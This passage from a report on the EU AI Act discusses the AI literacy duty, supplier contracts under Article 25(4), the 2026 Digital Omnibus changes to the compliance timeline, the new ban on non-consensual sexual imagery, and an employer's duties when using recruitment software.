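The Act doesn't prescribe a course, certificate or number of hours, so the centre can offer best practices but no guaranteed route to compliance. In a session at the Flanders AI Forum in October 2026, the centre and VAIA, the Flemish AI academy, argued that a uniform approach rarely works because different jobs and AI applications require different knowledge. This fits Article 4, which refers to people's experience and the context of use.

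The municipality's staff need to know different things about AI depending on their jobs, so a general presentation on its history would not help them much. The communications officer needs to recognise a deepfake and know when to add a caption. The counter clerks need to know that the chatbot can give a resident the wrong opening hours or the wrong list of documents, and how to report it. Whoever buys the software should understand the difference between a provider and a deployer.

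The centre has a checklist and a step-by-step guide for employers that don't know where to start. The checklist groups AI literacy into three clusters, which employers can turn into measures, training and skills. The September brAInfood sheet, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *AI-geletterdheid*, approaches the subject from three perspectives and gives an example of how a company can begin. Its subtitle is about moving from obligation to strategic advantage, and its introduction is about safe, effective and responsible use, so the August information sheet is a better starting point for an employer that only wants to know the legal minimum.

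It makes sense for the employer to keep a simple record of who received what training and why. Article 4 of the Act doesn't require one, but it imposes a best-efforts duty, so the employer would have to show the effort it made.

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which check compliance with most of the Act, including Article 4 on AI literacy. In Belgium, BIPT has published a list of information sources for developers and users of AI while it prepares a digital helpdesk. Under Article 4, it lists the centre first, ahead of the technology federation Agoria, VAIA, the Brussels institute FARI and the European Commission's own material. BIPT doesn't explain the order, and a place on the list isn't approval of any particular sheet. For Article 50, BIPT refers readers to the Commission's FAQ instead.

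The centre thinks the emphasis for AI literacy is now more on support from the Commission and the member states than on punishment. That fairly describes the lawmakers' intention, but they still refer to possible sanctions in recital 8, where they call AI literacy a strategic priority. The Act's own list of fines covers breaches of Articles 26 and 50 but not of Article 4, so any penalty for poor AI literacy has to come from national rules. A lack of training could also hurt an employer indirectly, for instance if a customer claims damages for an employee's mistake with an AI tool.

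### Policy prototyping and supplier contracts

The guides to Articles 4 and 50 explain rules that already apply. The centre also uses policy prototyping, in which practitioners try to apply a legal rule and researchers record where it fails or is unclear. Gils, Heymans, Ooms and De Bruyne tested the draft AI Act's transparency requirements this way and reported on the exercise in *From Policy to Practice*.

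The best-known comparable project is Open Loop, a programme that Meta supports. Gomes de Andrade and Zarra (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that it aims to test different approaches to laws before lawmakers enact them. In June and July 2022, Open Loop worked with two Estonian ministries and Malta's digital innovation authority to test parts of the Commission's proposal. The 62 participants, from more than 50 companies, commented on how clear and feasible selected articles were.

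Their comments on clarity deserve more trust than those on feasibility. If experienced people read the same sentence differently, it is unclear, and they gain little by pretending otherwise. But a company has an obvious interest in calling an expensive duty unworkable, and Meta itself has to comply with the Act. The centre has no products to sell under the Act, although the companies in its exercises have an interest in the result.

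The centre's 2026 exercise concerns Article 25(4), under which the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must set out the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms.

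The firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might rent a language model from one company and buy a program from another to extract data from CVs. To write its technical documentation, it needs to know how both perform and where they fail. It also needs a warning before the model changes, because a new version could rank the same applicants differently. But Article 25(4) doesn't specify how much detail the supplier must give, how early it must warn of an update, or whether the firm may run its own tests on the supplier's system. The supplier may regard some of the information as a trade secret. A small Flemish firm may also have little choice but to accept a large model company's standard terms, whatever the Act requires of them both.

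In October 2025 the centre reopened its call for participants on minimum requirements for IT contracts, in a post that Lightnews reproduces. It was looking for AI providers, companies that supply them, and lawyers with experience in drafting such contracts. Inviting both sides is a good choice, since a clause that seems clear to the buyer may require something the supplier can't deliver. Reopening the call suggests that suitable participants were hard to find.

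Even a handful of participants can uncover a real problem. If two experienced lawyers draft incompatible clauses from the same provision, that is useful for the AI Office to know before it recommends model terms. A small group of volunteers can't show how common the problem is or what it would cost the whole sector, and volunteers probably know more about the Act than the average company. A supplier may also agree to generous testing rights in a workshop but refuse them to a small customer when money is at stake. The participants can't establish that a clause is legally sufficient either, because only a court can do that.

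Companies can review their contracts without waiting for model terms. The centre's session on the AI Act at the Flanders AI Forum also covered supplier agreements, for companies that had already started work on compliance. The postponement of the high-risk rules is a weak reason to delay this review, because a firm that signs a three-year licence for a language model now may still be bound by its terms when those rules apply.

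## When each rule applies: the timeline and its 2026 revision

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but none of its duties applied to companies that day. The bans on certain practices applied first, six months later, because lawmakers considered those practices too harmful to allow for longer and companies need little preparation to stop them. High-risk systems take more work because the provider has to set up risk management and test its data, preferably against technical standards, and some providers need an outside body to assess the system. In 2024 the standards weren't ready and the member states still had to appoint supervisors. Guidelines, standards and voluntary codes should help companies and regulators as each stage begins, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

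The original dates below come from the 2024 text, which is still online as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*. The current dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First prohibitions and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
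| New prohibition on sexual content made without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models on the market before then) | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for the machine-readable marking by systems on the market before August |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
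| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. Member states also got an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where companies can test new AI systems under supervision.

### Why the dates changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law, described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Instead of setting a fixed new date, the Commission initially wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. In its summary for parliament, the Dutch government explained that the Annex III rules would start six months after that condition was met. The proposal also set latest possible start dates of 2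 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which Parliament and the Council eventually adopted as the fixed dates.

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators missed an expected deal in late April 2026 because they disagreed about the products in Annex I. The talks almost broke down, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, but the two sides reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council did so on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

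The main argument for delay was that companies couldn't reasonably comply with rules when the supporting standards were late. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union add that many national authorities weren't in place, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly. Industry welcomed the deal, according to ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*.

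The main objection was that postponement rewards waiting and leaves everyone less sure of the rules. The Dutch cabinet rejected a further delay, arguing that it would create more uncertainty for businesses, according to PONT Data & Privacy's *Cabinet supports Digital Omnibus, but puts the brakes on postponing AI Act* (2025). There was also concern about the people the high-risk rules protect. A parliamentary committee asked for advice on legal certainty and fundamental rights during the delay, according to a document of the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

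Fixed dates resolve much of the uncertainty, but the standards may still not be ready in time. The Omnibus postponed duties for both providers and deployers, although the case for delay is much stronger for providers. A software company needs to know how to prove that its system is accurate enough, but an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them.

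### The centre's timeline sheet

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society published its *AI Act timeline* on 26 August 2026, a month after the amendment took effect, though the sheet is dated July 2026. UNIZO, the Flemish organisation for self-employed people and small businesses, hosts a copy of the English version, so the sheet reaches companies through an umbrella organisation, as the centre originally planned.

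The sheet marks unchanged dates with a white bar, dates that no longer apply with a red bar, and new dates or duties with a green bar. Readers who only want the current dates and duties can skip the red bars. Anyone with an older compliance plan can use them to look up an old deadline and see where it moved.

The dates for companies in the centre's sheet match the amending regulation. So does the endpoint in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, where the main stages are expected to be complete by 2 August 2028. The centre's sheet continues to 2030 because some older systems have extra time to comply.

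Two simplifications could mislead an employer. On the web page that accompanies the sheet, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij writes that the AI Act applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Only the high-risk rules start then; the bans, the literacy duty and the transparency duties already apply to these systems. The sheet is correct on this point, but it lists only providers' duties under the two high-risk dates. The deployer's duties in Article 26 start on the same dates.

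### The new ban

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited two more kinds of AI system. One generates or manipulates realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The immediate reason for the change was "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

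The test for a provider concerns the system it puts on the market. The provider breaks the ban in either of these cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

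A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes shampoo advertisements with a badly secured image generator doesn't violate the ban if the generator once produces a nude by accident, though the generator's provider probably does. A photo studio that gets around a well-secured generator's safeguards to make a nude image of a client violates the ban, but the provider may have done everything the law requires.

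The centre first describes the ban as covering systems that "can" generate such material, which would include almost every capable image generator. It then corrects this by giving both provider tests, but omits the duty to correct misuse. The timeline sheet gives only the first description, so a software company that reads only the sheet could wrongly conclude that its general-purpose image tool is illegal.

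The centre calls deployers *gebruikers* (users), which can also mislead readers here because the ban doesn't cover purely personal use. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may well be breaking criminal law, but not this ban.

### The other changes on the centre's list

**Sensitive data and bias.** Checking whether software disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin may require knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR gives special protection to such data, as it does to data on health or religion. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

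The centre correctly explains that the use must be strictly necessary and that synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose. It summarises the remaining conditions as "appropriate safeguards", which hides how strict they are. The organisation must restrict and document access to the data, record why it needed it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. It may not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it, so an employer can't simply send its applicants' ethnic data to the software supplier for a test. For the newly included organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The GDPR continues to apply, and Article 4a doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias.

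This part of the amendment was controversial. In a Staten-Generaal document, members of the Dutch parliament ask the cabinet what it thinks of the European data protection authorities' advice to limit such use strictly. The permission is already in force because lawmakers moved it out of the postponed chapter so that providers could start testing.

The centre correctly writes that AI-enabled machines need to comply only with the safety rules of their own sector, but it doesn't mention that those rules will change. The lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly. They also ordered the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other Annex I products. The maker of a robot arm that uses AI to stop when a person comes too close can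 therefore expect rules on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight, and will probably have to restart its preparations if it cancels them after reading "exempted".

**Small mid-caps** are companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) but have fewer than 750 employees and stay within a limit on turnover or assets. They still have to meet the high-risk requirements, but may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. The centre refers to this as a wider "exemption", which is too strong a word. Only SMEs can use the further simplification of quality management in Article 63.

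Mid-caps also now face lower fines for most breaches, with the maximum set at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. A mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million that breaks a high-risk duty risks at most EUR 3 million (3%) instead of EUR 15 million. The new limit doesn't cover breaches of the prohibitions, for which the same company still risks up to EUR 35 million. SMEs get the lower maximum for those breaches too.

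Some product laws listed in Annex I may already protect people as well as the AI Act does. Where they do, the Commission can limit certain AI Act requirements, and it must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The centre mentions the condition of equivalent protection and, on the sheet, the Commission's role. However, it refers to Annex I as a whole, although the Commission can limit requirements only for products in Section A. Manufacturers can't decide for themselves that their sector's law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission can't limit the deployer's duties in Article 26.

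The centre also lists a rule that providers of systems covered by both Section A of Annex I and Annex III follow the conformity assessment in the product law. The centre calls this an exception in favour of Annex I systems, but it concerns only the assessment procedure. The amendment doesn't specify which of the two deadlines applies, so it's safer to prepare for the December 2027 deadline.

Some Annex I systems may no longer be high-risk. Under the amendment, AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows all these changes in the full law, with deleted text in red and new text in green.

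### An employer with bought recruitment software

Recruitment is among the high-risk uses with a new deadline, as van Druten notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier examples buys a finished program that ranks job applicants. It is the deployer, and some of its duties don't wait for 2027:

- **Since 2 February 2025:** The chain must take measures for the AI literacy of its HR staff, under the softer wording since July 2026. It may not use software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and this ban most likely covers job interviews too.
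- **Since 2 August 2026:** If the program includes a chatbot that talks to applicants, its provider must make clear that it is a machine. The chain should check that the notice is there.
- **From 2 December 2027:** The high-risk rules apply. The provider must have completed the conformity assessment, and the chain has its own duties under Article 26.

By that last date, the chain must be ready to:

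- use the program according to the provider's instructions
- give a competent HR officer the authority to overrule the rankings
- make sure that the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the program, and suspend it and report the problem if it creates a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them

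If it also ranks its own staff for promotion, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. The GDPR applies throughout, including its limits on fully automated rejections.

The start date is harder to determine for Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk classification that the article depends on, but not the article itself. A rejected applicant could already ask for an explanation, so the chain would be wise to have one ready.

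The chain may also have no Article 26 duties in December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The centre mentions this exception in its sheet but doesn't explain how far it reaches. According to recital 39, the exception applies if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the deadline. A provider could therefore sell an unchanged program to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The lawmakers also gave companies 16 more months to bring systems to market on these terms when they moved the deadline, which strengthens the objection that the delay weakens protection.

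The chain shouldn't count on this, because recruitment software rarely stays the same for long. If the supplier replaces the underlying language model in 2028, that could be a significant change, and the chain might not notice it. Its contract should state when this version first came onto the market and require the supplier to announce design changes in advance. A municipality with the same software can't wait as long, because providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.
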